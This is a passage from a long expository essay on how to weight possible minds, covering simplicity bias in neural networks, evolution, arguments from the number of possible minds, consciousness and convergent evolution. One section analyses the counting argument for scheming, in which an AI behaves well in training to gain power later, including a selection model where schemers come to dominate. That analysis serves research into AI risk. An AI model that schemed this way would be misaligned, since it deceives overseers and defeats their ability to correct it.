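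Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in 10^18. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(89r). The most common function therefore had a probability of about 1 per cent, compared with 3 × 10^−39 under equal weighting. The rarest functions never appeared in the sample, but if the same formula holds for them, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. About half of the total probability would then fall on the 2^64 most common functions, which are fewer than one in 10^19 of all functions.

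The common functions were also simple, in that their strings of 128 answers compressed well. Common functions also tended to be simpler when the researchers measured simplicity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how easily changing the input changed the answer. The results were much the same whether they drew the weights from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. They found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

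To explain the pattern, they used an upper bound that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for maps of many kinds:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b).

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input to the map produces the output x. K̃(x) is a computable estimate of x's Kolmogorov complexity, such as the compressed length of x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. If a is 1, every 10 extra bits of estimated complexity reduce the upper bound on an output's probability by a factor of about a thousand.

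The bound holds because an output that comes up often has a short description. To describe an output x, we can describe the map, tell a computer to run it on every input and rank the outputs by frequency, and give x's place in the ranking. At most 1/P(x) outputs can be as common as x, so stating its place takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. Therefore, if the map is easy to describe, a complex output can't be common.

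But simple outputs can be rare. A map that copies every input unchanged obeys the bound, yet gives all outputs the same probability. We can use the bound to predict what form any bias will take, but we need an experiment to find out whether a given map is biased. The advantage over the universal prior, which the bound resembles, is that we can count how often a process yields each output, so the weights don't depend on a choice of reference machine.

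Most of the 2^128 functions have no pattern that would shorten their description, but random weights repeatedly produce functions that do. So a group that makes up a large majority when all functions count equally can have a small share of the probability when each function is weighted by how likely a process is to produce it.

### Does training follow the volumes?

Training starts from random weights, but gradient descent, the training method described earlier, could favour functions that random sampling hardly ever finds. If the share of training runs that end at each function matches the share of weight-space volume that produces it, then the architecture, rather than the training algorithm, determines most of the process measure.

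Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how likely training is to produce a given function with how likely random weights are to produce it, given that they fit the training data. The main task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd after training on 10,000 images. They identified each function by its answers on 100 other images, so there were 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions that fitted the training data. They trained a million networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a few examples at a time, and counted how often each function resulted. Sampling random weights until they fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so they estimated the probabilities for random weights with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

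The same few tens of functions held 90 per cent of the weight under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. On average, the trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the 100 test images wrong and the random draws 1.61 per cent, whereas more than half of all the functions that fitted the training data would have got 47 to 53 images wrong. The probabilities also agreed, sometimes less closely, for other training algorithms and for networks that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map largely determines which functions training produces, and that settings such as the number of examples per step have smaller effects.

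Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, did the random sampling directly. Their "guess and check" method draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. This is only practical with very little data, so they used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The network had over 10,000 weights, and some settings of those weights fit the training images but misclassified all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found by guess and check were about as accurate on the test images as those trained with SGD. This led to the volume hypothesis, that solutions which work on new cases fill more of weight space than solutions which only fit the training data. However, the comparison was between networks with a similar training loss, and Chiang acknowledges in slides that SGD does much better without that restriction.

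Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn these uniformly between −1 and 1, which made them so large that SGD almost stopped improving once it had fitted the data. Using 16 images of zeros and sevens, Peleg and Hein got 83.6 per cent accuracy from SGD with those starting weights and 82.8 per cent from guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change. Making the network wider helped SGD but not random sampling, and making it deeper harmed both. SGD found the best solutions in this experiment even though they filled only a small part of the volume of weights that fitted the data.

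Mingard's team used 10,000 training images, while Peleg and Hein used 16. This may explain some of the difference, because more solutions fit a smaller dataset. The infinite-width approximation may explain some of it too. In either case, the volumes alone are not a safe substitute for the process measure, so we have to include the training rule and its starting weights.

### Measuring volumes since 2025

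These experiments used small networks or very little data. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) introduced a method that works on larger networks. They start from a trained network and move its weights in a random direction until its outputs change by more than a set amount. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the volume of the region of weight space where the network behaves almost the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random starting weights would fall in that region with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000.

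That figure is for the behaviour of one particular network. Nobody knows how many other regions of weight space hold equally good language models, so we can't infer the chance of drawing a good one at random. Still, guess and check would never find this network, although an ordinary training run did.

Scherlis and Belrose also found that a network's volume generally shrinks as it learns. An image network they trained to fit its training set but do badly on certain held-out images ended with a smaller volume than a normally trained one. Both results fit the volume hypothesis. But the simplest form of their estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and they don't know how close their improved version comes to the truth. They consider it "likely false" that training samples solutions in exact proportion to volume. A weaker hypothesis, which they find more reasonable,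 compares only the total volumes of separate low-error regions. They also suggest measuring the set of *starting* weights from which training arrives at a given behaviour, which would give the process measure itself.

A theorem from October 2026 shows that volume can be enough for good performance on new cases. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, suppose that a small network, with w units in each layer and d layers, accounts for the data. They then pick a larger network, with W units in each layer and D layers, uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. With high probability, the share of new cases it gets wrong is at most about

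wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling the width W doubles this bound, while the number of weights roughly quadruples. The proof works by fitting the small network inside the larger one. Many of the larger network's weights can then vary without much effect on its output, so the good solutions fill a large volume. Madhow and Wang also prove a version in which some of the training labels are wrong. Their random choice isn't a practical way to train a network, however, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent makes a similar choice.

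Language models are a more complicated case because their post-training starts from weights that pretraining has already shaped. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to the weights of pretrained models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights. In larger models, a greater share of these changes improved the score on a given task. Such improvements are extremely rare near untrained weights. Most of the improved versions did better on one task but worse on others. For models of up to 8 billion weights, a majority vote among the 50 best random variants mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods, although part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

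The behaviours found near the pretrained weights depend on the pretraining data. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue curves. When a network had been trained on several kinds of curve, small random changes to its weights made it continue a line in many different ways. When it had been trained only on straight lines, the same changes had almost no effect. So the process measure for a language model's final behaviour depends on both pretraining and later training, and pretraining influences which results are easy to reach later.

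### Simple forms in evolution

Many genomes can lead to the same body, much as many weight settings lead to the same function. Suppose a form requires 10 particular letters in a stretch of 100 letters of DNA, and a more complex form requires 20. DNA has four letters, so 4^90 sequences give the simpler form and 4^80 give the more complex one. Before any selection, a random sequence is therefore 4^10, or about a million, times as likely to produce the simpler form.

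Louis and his collaborators have looked for this bias in real molecules. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds back on itself, and different chains can fold into the same shape. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the bound that links probability to complexity describes the map from RNA sequences to shapes very well. *Goal assembly as a formalism of evolvable design* (2025) cites two 2022 papers from Louis's group that apply the idea to evolution. In one, Iain Johnston and others argue that symmetry and simplicity arise in evolution because simple forms need less genetic information. In the other, Dingle, Fatme Ghaddar and others find that natural RNA shapes are the ones that random sequences produce most often.

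Selection hasn't acted on the random sequences, so the match suggests that the map from sequence to shape explains much of why some RNA shapes exist and others don't. Selection can only favour a shape once mutation has produced it, and mutation may hardly ever produce the rare ones. This may also help explain the gaps that Solé and colleagues found between known living systems, because some combinations of traits may be viable but hard for genomes to reach.

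Simplicity can also come from the environment. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that the best solution to a problem is often simple when the problem is governed by simple physical laws. A symmetrical form might therefore be common because many genomes produce it, because selection favours it, or both. Comparing natural RNA with random sequences helps separate these explanations. We can't grow animals from random genomes to make the same comparison for brains, so we don't know how far the RNA result extends to minds.

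### Which processes count

Even for a single neuron, the weight each function gets depends on the starting distribution. If the engineer fixed the constant at 1 instead of drawing it at random, "always 1" would come up in four of nine settings and "always 0" in none. Real networks require many more such choices. The essay *Thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* attributes the success of deep learning largely to deliberate choices of architecture and training settings. Developers keep the combinations that work, so a process measure for trained networks partly reflects what developers were looking for. They also choose the data, which for language models is mostly human writing.

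The results on simplicity concern functions much smaller than minds, such as tables of 128 yes-or-no answers, which have no goals. The most common functions in random networks may be too simple to do anything useful. To study capable minds, we would want the distribution over only the capable results, and we can't infer from a bias towards simplicity whether those minds would be like ours. In a network trained on human writing, the simplest function that predicts the text well might represent things much as people do, or it might use a shortcut that no person would.

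There is also no single process by which to weight minds. Suppose that training on human text produces alien minds 5 per cent of the time, and that artificial evolution in a simulated world does so 90 per cent of the time. Then 47.5 per cent of minds are alien if each process supplies half of them, but just under 6 per cent are if text training supplies 99 per cent. To say what share of all *possible* minds is alien, we would have to choose weights for all possible processes, which raises the same difficulties as choosing weights for minds.

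A forecaster can reply that only the processes that will actually run matter. How many developers will train on human text and how many will try artificial evolution are questions of fact. The answers are uncertain, but evidence can improve them, whereas it can't help us choose between assigning equal weights on a scale of discount factors and on a scale of horizons. If 99 in every 100 future minds will come from text training, a forecaster can mostly ignore what artificial evolution would have produced.

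The forecaster still has to decide whether to count training runs or copies in use. The two counts can give very different shares, as with the three game-playing programs. Runs are the right thing to count when predicting what the next training run will produce, and copies when predicting what sort of mind people will meet.

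## Arguments from the number of possible minds

Some of the best-known arguments about possible minds start from a large number. One is that there are so many ways to design a mind that AIs needn't resemble us. Another is that so many goals could lead an AI to deceive its trainers that training will probably produce a deceiver. A third is that there are probably so many intelligent species in the universe that ours is unlikely to be the only conscious one. We can't turn any of these numbers into a probability without a measure, and the three arguments need different measures.

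### The width of mind-space

In Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, all the humans who have ever lived make up a single tiny dot in an enormous space of designs. Humans all have a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum, a thalamus and so on, whereas the term "artificial intelligence" covers everything outside the dot. The argument runs:

1. Designing a mind involves at least a billion choices between two options.
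2. So there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs, a number about 301 million digits long.
3. If even one design lacks a property P, the claim that every mind has P is false. If even one design has P, the claim that some mind has it is true.
4. So we should be much more doubtful of claims about all minds than of claims about at least one.

Step 2 assumes that every combination of choices gives a working mind, which is unlikely. But even if half of the choices had to go one particular way for the mind to work, 2^500,000,000 designs would remain.

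Step 4 is less secure. Arbital describes the number of designs as the number of chances for a universal claim to be false, but extra designs only add chances if they can differ in whether they have P. For example, if minds are programs, Rice's theorem implies that no mind can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do, however many designs there are. Capability might likewise require our concepts, in which case every capable mind would have them. The number of designs is a reason to doubt this, but doesn't rule it out.

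We also can't infer how common P is from the number of possible designs. If P depends on just one of the billion choices, half of the designs have it. If P requires 20 choices to go a particular way, about one design in a million has it. If P is absent only when 20 choices go a particular way, all but about one in a million have it. The total number of designs is the same in all three cases, and "every mind has P" is false in each.

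Arbital doesn't claim otherwise, and says we can still think about what most designs are like. It adds that if we dislike a property that most designs have, we may be able to find an unusual design without it. That conclusion doesn't need a measure either, but it does depend on engineers being able to find and build such a design.

### How much of the space real minds occupy

In a later version of Yudkowsky's map, mind-space is a giant sphere, with all humans still in one tiny corner. He compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine but slightly different colours. This version does suggest a measure, volume, by which the human share looks negligible.

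A reply from 2023 is that real things described by many measurements almost never fill a sphere. They cluster on thin, twisted surfaces with vast gaps in between. For example, a room has three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to specify a point on a crumpled sheet of paper inside it. We can learn very little about the sheet from the room's volume.

On this view, the powerful minds that people could build soon also lie on a thin surface in the space of possible minds. Few learning methods work well, and researchers and evolution have found similar ones, which learn mostly by prediction and use a smaller amount of reward to direct behaviour. Few bodies of data are large enough to train a powerful AI, and most of them consist of human writing. Since the data contain far more information than the design of the network or the training algorithm, they determine most of what the finished mind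 is like.

Some experiments support part of this. Researchers have trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 quantities. This shows that one 40-dimensional slice of weight space contains a good classifier, but other good classifiers may lie outside it. Other researchers have joined parts of networks from separate training runs into a single working network. The original networks had similar architectures and were trained on similar data, which could explain why their parts were compatible.

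Yudkowsky's defenders can accept the thin surface and keep his conclusion. Suppose that mind-space has only 40 dimensions, and that humans vary along three of them and are alike on the other 37, which is roughly what the comparison with cars meant. Even if a mind counts as human-like whenever it falls within a band covering a tenth of the range on each of those 37 dimensions, human-like minds fill only one part in 10^37 of the volume.

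Volume is still a form of equal weighting, however, and we can't infer from the 40 dimensions where training will put its results. If each of the 37 traits had a 99 per cent chance of landing in the human band, independently of the others, about 69 per cent of trained minds would be human-like on all of them. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the figure would be about seven in a trillion. The 2023 reply therefore depends mainly on its claim about data, which is a claim about the process measure, and the low dimension adds little support by itself. It is a separate question how far human writing passes on human motives as well as human ways of describing things.

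### Counting goals

The next argument is about AIs that behave well in training only because good behaviour will help them gain power later. An AI of this kind is a schemer. The AI safety researcher Carlsmith, in *The counting argument for scheming*, part of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), imagines developers who reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training episode. An AI that did well might value the coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. A schemer, by contrast, could value almost anything that it hopes to bring about after the episode, and collect coins in the meantime. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument is:

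1. To get high reward without scheming, an AI needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can get high reward with any of a very wide range of goals.
3. So, among the possible AIs that get high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith states openly that Premise 2 assumes scheming works, for instance that behaving well stops training from changing the AI's goal. He also notes that the set of possible goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count, although a network's weights can take only finitely many settings on any real computer.

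The strict argument is better than the cruder argument that a good AI will be hard to build because most goals are bad. Carlsmith compares the cruder argument to saying that cars must be very hard to build because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. That reasoning leaves out the builder. The strict argument partly accounts for the builder, because it compares only AIs that have already done well in training.

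But step 4 follows only if training is equally likely to produce each of the AIs that remain, and Carlsmith doesn't think we can assume that. He gives the example of guessing where Bob ate in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which food Bob likes, the ratio is of limited use, because he may prefer Mexican food and go to a Mexican restaurant. Training might similarly favour non-schemers as a class. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of goals that remain possible. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the ratio, and a very large training run might have more than a million. This shows that training could avoid producing schemers despite the ratio, but it doesn't show that training would do so.

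Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still get high reward, so unless we have a strong reason to think that training won't select one, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters, because it makes scheming more plausible than a motive that depends on one peculiar goal, such as Carlsmith's example of an AI that behaves well to get its developers a pay rise. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspects that it appeals to him partly because he has spent time among people who take scheming seriously.

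To put a figure on Carlsmith's uncertainty, suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that training treats all high-reward goals alike, and an 80 per cent chance that it favours non-schemers so strongly that schemers almost never result. The probability of a schemer is then almost exactly 20 per cent, whether there are 2^100 or 2^1,000 schemer-like goals for every other goal. Once the ratio is large, that probability depends almost entirely on what we believe about training.

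### The same argument about overfitting

Critics of the strict argument have pointed out that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that training should nearly always produce networks that overfit. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Networks that do well on new examples have to compute fairly specific functions, whereas those that overfit can do almost anything outside the training data, so there are more ways to overfit.

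The critics' example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If any pair can be assigned any sum, there are 19,999^100,000,000 mappings, or about 10^430,100,828. Training on 992 correct additions leaves about 10^430,096,561 mappings that fit the training data perfectly. On average, these mappings get only one in 19,999 of the remaining additions right, yet trained networks learn to add numbers that weren't in their training data.

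Researchers can deliberately make networks overfit badly, but Scherlis and Belrose found that these networks fill less of weight space than ordinary ones do. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) confirmed this for two standard image datasets, even when the wrongly labelled examples added to the training data made up only about 3 per cent of it.

One response to the parody is that it should count programs, or settings of the weights, instead of functions. Suppose a network can store a megabyte, or 8 million bits, and think of its contents as a program. A table of the training data might take up half of that, leaving 4 million bits that can be set in any way. A simple rule that fits the same data might take up a kilobyte, leaving 7,992,000 bits free. There are then 2^4,000,000 programs with the table and 2^7,992,000 with the rule, so counting programs leads to the correct prediction that the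 network will learn the rule.

This saves counting as a method but leaves the conclusion about scheming open. The count of programs depends on how many bits it takes to specify a schemer. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying any one goal takes 300 bits, that only one goal leads to good behaviour without scheming, and that 2^100 goals lead to scheming. If a schemer needs no other special machinery, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 2^100 to 1. But if it takes another 150 bits to work out when to behave well and when to stop, non-schemers outnumber schemers by 2^50 to 1. An AI that already has to plan strategically for its ordinary work might not need the extra bits. People on both sides accept that nobody understands weight space well enough to do this calculation for a real network.

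If we could do it, the weights would come from a process measure, and the argument would no longer use the principle of indifference.

### What success on new cases shows about goals

The parody is strongest against the strict argument, which Carlsmith explains but doesn't rely on. The critics think it also defeats the hazy version, because for a long time there also seemed to be many ways for networks to overfit, and this turned out to be a poor guide to what they would do. A defender can answer that before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, even though the prediction turned out to be false.

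The success of trained networks on new cases is little evidence against scheming by itself. It suggests that training favours networks that generalise over networks that memorise their data, but we learn little from this about whether it favours non-schemers over schemers. A schemer has the same goal in training and afterwards, and has a reason to do well on new cases that resemble the training cases, so tests that catch memorisation would miss it. To count the success of deep learning against scheming, we need to know what training favours and whether schemers have less of it.

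Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it could count in either direction. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that many ways of generalizing from the training data fit it equally well. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that complies with them on most training inputs may be simpler than one that captures them. *Scheming AIs* includes a related argument that an AI with a simpler goal can store it in fewer weights and use the rest to get more reward.

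The critics reply that "simple" has no fixed meaning here. If it means "likely to result from training", we can't use simplicity to predict what training will produce. If it means what experiments on networks have measured, simplicity may count against scheming, since networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, and a schemer has to behave very differently after a subtle sign that nobody is watching. But this tendency concerns the network's behaviour, and it is unclear whether it extends to the plans of a system that reasons about its situation.

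### Whether goals are separate parts

Huemer's version of the principle of indifference might seem to rescue the strict argument. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, his rule lets us give equal weight to each goal but not to each behaviour, and the parody about overfitting no longer works. Some accounts of scheming do describe an AI as a general system for achieving goals, with a slot that could hold any goal.

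The critics deny that AIs are likely to be built this way. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and could not take the shortcuts that a specialised system can. Networks generally do better when training adjusts all their parts together for one task.

They also argue that a goal inside a system need not be the goal of the system. Suppose a hospital's planning software asks a language model for several plans for an operation, and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the software considered a vast number of plans, it would find strange ones that happened to get good ratings, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre without ever operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing patients to prevent lawsuits.

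The critics hold that talk of goals mostly summarises behaviour. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at other small black dots. In a pond where nearly all such dots are flies, we can describe its goal as catching flies or as catching small black dots. If no further fact determines which goal the frog has, then counting the goals compatible with its behaviour is only counting descriptions of that behaviour.

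But the descriptions no longer agree when someone flicks black pellets at the frog, and the worry about scheming concerns what an AI will do in circumstances that training didn't include. Goals can also explain behaviour. A man buys a ticket to New York because he wants to be in New York, and an AI that plans over long periods might represent its aims just as explicitly. Even so, this does little to help the strict argument. If an AI has a separate goal, training produced it and therefore explains it, so on Huemer's own rule the probability weights should come from the training process.

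### Asking which motives get selected

The behavioural selection model, proposed in 2025, replaces the count with the question of which motivations would cause themselves to be selected. A motivation leads to actions, and training strengthens whatever produced the actions that earned more reward. In Carlsmith's example, a desire for gold coins would cause itself to be selected, but a desire to paint walls would do so only if the AI worked out that collecting coins now would let it paint walls later.

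The question rules out a great many motives, but leaves several that lead to the same behaviour. We can write the relation roughly as

share after selection ∝ share before selection × how strongly training favours the resulting behaviour.

Suppose that 1 per cent of candidate AIs start out as schemers, and that each round of selection triples the ratio of schemers to other candidates, perhaps because schemers take more care to impress whoever is grading them. After five rounds, that ratio has risen from 1:99 to 243:99, so 71 per cent of the candidates are schemers. If schemers are only as good as the others at earning reward, their share stays at 1 per cent, and if scheming takes effort away from the task, their share falls.

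The number of possible goals matters only for the share before selection, and it doesn't determine that share by itself. Still, the model is an improvement, because people can test many of its parts by varying the rewards, observing which behaviour training strengthens, and checking what the AI does when good behaviour is no longer rewarded.

### Typicality and consciousness

The arguments so far use large numbers to make other minds seem unlike ours. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, use a large number to argue for a similarity. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, where these terms describe only what it does. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

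1. Behavioural sophistication has evolved, or will evolve, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
2. We should assume by default that we aren't specially privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings with respect to consciousness.
3. If only we, or we and a few others, were conscious, we would be specially privileged.
4. So we should assume by default that we aren't unusual among such beings in being conscious.
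5. If some of them weren't conscious, we'd expect a striking difference between them and the rest. So, without specific grounds for doubt, we should attribute consciousness to any of them.

The figure of a thousand in premise 1 is cautious, since it amounts to about one for every billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel's *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* cites a survey in which scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy.

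Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that step 4 doesn't fully establish step 5, because if a tenth of sophisticated species were conscious, we would be only mildly lucky to belong to one. To support step 5, they also appeal to symmetry and simplicity, arguing that consciousness is unlikely to be distributed arbitrarily.

This argument needs a measure only on the sophisticated species that exist at some time in our universe, not on all possible minds, and it treats our species as a typical member of that group. The choice of group, or reference class, matters a great deal. For example, we are very unusual in being conscious among things that contain carbon, which include lumps of coal. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that typicality is only a default for cases where we lack evidence. We already know that coal isn't conscious, but we don't know whether sophisticated aliens are, so the default applies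 to them.

A harder problem is that nobody could have discovered that they weren't conscious. Suppose there are a thousand sophisticated species, and either all of them are conscious or only one is. If our species is like a random draw from the thousand, the chance that it would be conscious is 1 on the first hypothesis and 1/1,000 on the second, so our being conscious favours the first by a thousand to one. If our species is instead like a random draw from the conscious species, it was certain to be conscious on either hypothesis, so our being conscious favours neither.

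Schwitzgebel and Pober recognise this and choose the first way of drawing. They suggest defining observers by their behaviour and imagining a neutral alien looking at us and at the other sophisticated species. To this alien, we would be one species among many. That standpoint is reasonable, but we have to adopt it before the number of species can support the argument. Someone who insists that only conscious beings belong in the reference class would need other grounds for finding it odd that consciousness arose only here.

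They also need consciousness to be the sort of property that calls for an explanation. Any particular five-card hand is improbable, but only a few, such as a royal flush, make us suspect the dealer. One possible explanation is that a royal flush has a shorter description. But as they note, the length of a description depends on the language, just as the universal prior depends on the reference machine.

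Machines also complicate the reference class. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't apply their default to what they call consciousness mimics. A mimic has an outward feature because of its resemblance to something else and how an onlooker responds to that resemblance, as when a harmless butterfly has the markings of a poisonous one. They argue that language models are largely mimics, because pretraining rewards them for matching human text. A chatbot's friendly greeting is therefore poor evidence that it feels friendly, though it might.

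If today's AIs are behaviourally sophisticated and we knew that they weren't conscious, we would already be special within the reference class. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that we could avoid this conclusion by supposing that mimics are rare in the universe, leaving them out of the class, or staying agnostic about whether they are conscious. Whether mimics are rare depends on whether we count kinds or copies, since a civilisation might design only a few kinds but run billions of copies of each.

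In their second paper, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue for a weaker conclusion, that consciousness is possible in bodies made of very different materials from ours. This requires only that some differently built species be conscious. They point out that thousands of other sets of amino acids would match ours on certain useful properties, and that life in sulphuric acid might use silicon widely. But we can't infer how often life uses each chemistry from the number that would work. If early conditions nearly always led to chemistry like ours, all conscious species could share that chemistry without any special luck on our part.

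### Which inferences survive

Some of these conclusions need no measure, or only a weak one, but others fail once we ask which things have equal weight and why.

| Inference | What needs weights | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| There are very many designs, so some mind probably lacks P | Nothing, if designs can differ in P | Yes, unless something forces P on all of them |
| There are very many designs, so most minds lack P | Designs | No |
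| Humans fill a tiny volume, so the AIs people build will be alien | Results of the training that people will do | No |
| More goals lead to scheming, so training will probably produce a schemer | AIs that get high reward in training | Only if training treats those goals roughly alike |
| Many goals lead to scheming, so we should take it seriously | Beliefs about what training favours | Yes, for someone without good evidence that training avoids it |
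| There are many sophisticated species, so most are probably conscious | Species that exist at some time | As a default, if we are typical of such species and consciousness isn't arbitrary |

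## What convergent evolution shows about minds

Convergent evolution occurs when lineages facing similar demands independently evolve similar features. Sharks and dolphins are the main example in Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023). Their ancestors looked very different, but both lineages evolved streamlined bodies, which save energy when chasing prey through water. Animals can help show whether minds converge too, because they did not learn to think from human writing. But all known life shares an ancestor, so we have only one run of evolution. We can treat two branches as separate runs only if neither inherited the feature in question.

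### What counts as a separate origin

Güntürkün and Bugnyar (2016), in *Cognition without Cortex*, call a shared trait homologous if we can trace it back without a break to a common ancestor. The trait is convergent if the last common ancestor lacked it and each lineage evolved it independently under similar pressures. In parallel evolution, both lineages start with a similar ancestral trait and then independently evolve the same change. We can't tell which of the three occurred from how common a trait is. All living birds have feathers because they inherited them from their last common ancestor, so thousands of feathered species represent only one origin.

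Eyes are harder to classify. An octopus has a camera eye much like ours, with a lens that focuses an image on a light-sensitive retina. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans probably had only simple light-sensitive spots, and the two eyes are laid out differently. In ours, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind the retina, so it has no blind spot.

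Yet both animals, like flies, use versions of the same gene, Pax6, early in eye development. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched the gene on in parts of fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse version of the gene also produced eyes, but they were fly eyes. So Pax6 can start the construction of an eye without specifying which kind. The two animals evolved the camera design independently, but they inherited Pax6, and probably some type of light-sensing cell, from their common ancestor.

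*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. This is strong evidence that animals with the inherited machinery for such eyes readily evolve them, but much weaker evidence about animals without it. Kulveit and Hadshar think every case of convergence depends on conditions like this. They use "basin" to mean the range of starting points and environments from which selection pulls lineages towards the same result. Sharks and dolphins were both in the basin for their shared shape partly because both already had backbones.

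### Replaying the tape

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that most outcomes of evolution depend on accidents. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined going back to the distant past and letting evolution run again, a thought experiment that American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* recounts. He expected a different result, because a major change at any step "would have altered the final result". In Scientific American's *Does Evolution Repeat Itself?*, the biologist Jonathan Losos summarizes Gould's view as the claim that humans would never evolve again in a million replays, and adds that no data supported it at the time.

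As *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out, "contingency" can mean an unlikely event, or an event that depends on an earlier one and may be quite likely once that has happened. Gould's argument relies mostly on the second meaning. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains one way this dependence arises. Some mutations help only when certain others are already present, so lineages that pick up different early mutations can differ in which later ones would help them. If every mutation helped or harmed an organism regardless of its other mutations, later changes wouldn't depend on earlier ones.

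Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the many features that have evolved repeatedly. He thinks there are only a few good solutions to the problems organisms face, so the same ones keep evolving. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he finds convergence even among microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved the rotary motors they use to swim, and both groups include species adapted to extreme heat and salt.

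Gould and Conway Morris could both be right about some outcomes, since a replay of evolution might never produce *Homo sapiens* but still produce fast swimmers with streamlined bodies. They disagree about which of these outcomes intelligence more closely resembles. Losos now thinks that listing more examples of convergence, or of failures to converge, no longer settles much. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, he says that both are common in nature and that researchers should now ask why convergence occurs in some cases and not in others.

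In his 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*, the philosopher of biology Russell Powell argues that many of the standard examples involve relatives that inherited the same ways of building a body, so they are poor evidence against Gould. He thinks minds are better evidence, because arthropods, molluscs and vertebrates separately evolved image-forming eyes, and brains that use them to guide an active body, from ancestors with much simpler nervous systems. On his view, a replay of evolution might produce minds without producing any familiar animals, although he is more doubtful that it would produce anything like human technology.

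### Bacteria and lizards

Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria from the same starting point. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports on twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli* that Lenski's laboratory has kept since 1988. The bacteria live on a limited supply of glucose in a medium that also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Billions of mutations occurred in each population, but no population evolved the ability to use citrate for more than 30,000 generations, and only one had done so by generation 31,500.

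A few wild *E. coli* can also live on citrate, but National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* explains that they acquired a ring of DNA from another species. Lenski's bacteria could not have copied the ability this way, because they had no such rings and lived with no other species. When Zachary Blount searched the laboratory's frozen samples, he found no citrate users before generation 31,500, when they made up 0.5 per cent of the population. A thousand generations later they had reached 19 per cent.

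Either this population had happened to get one extremely rare mutation, or earlier changes had made the ability to use citrate easier to evolve. To find out which, Blount revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. A rare mutation that didn't depend on the past would be equally likely from any starting point. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, citrate users evolved much more often from the later samples in all three sets of replays. The result supports Gould's kind of dependence on history, and shows that an outcome can be very unlikely from one starting point but much more likely from a later one.

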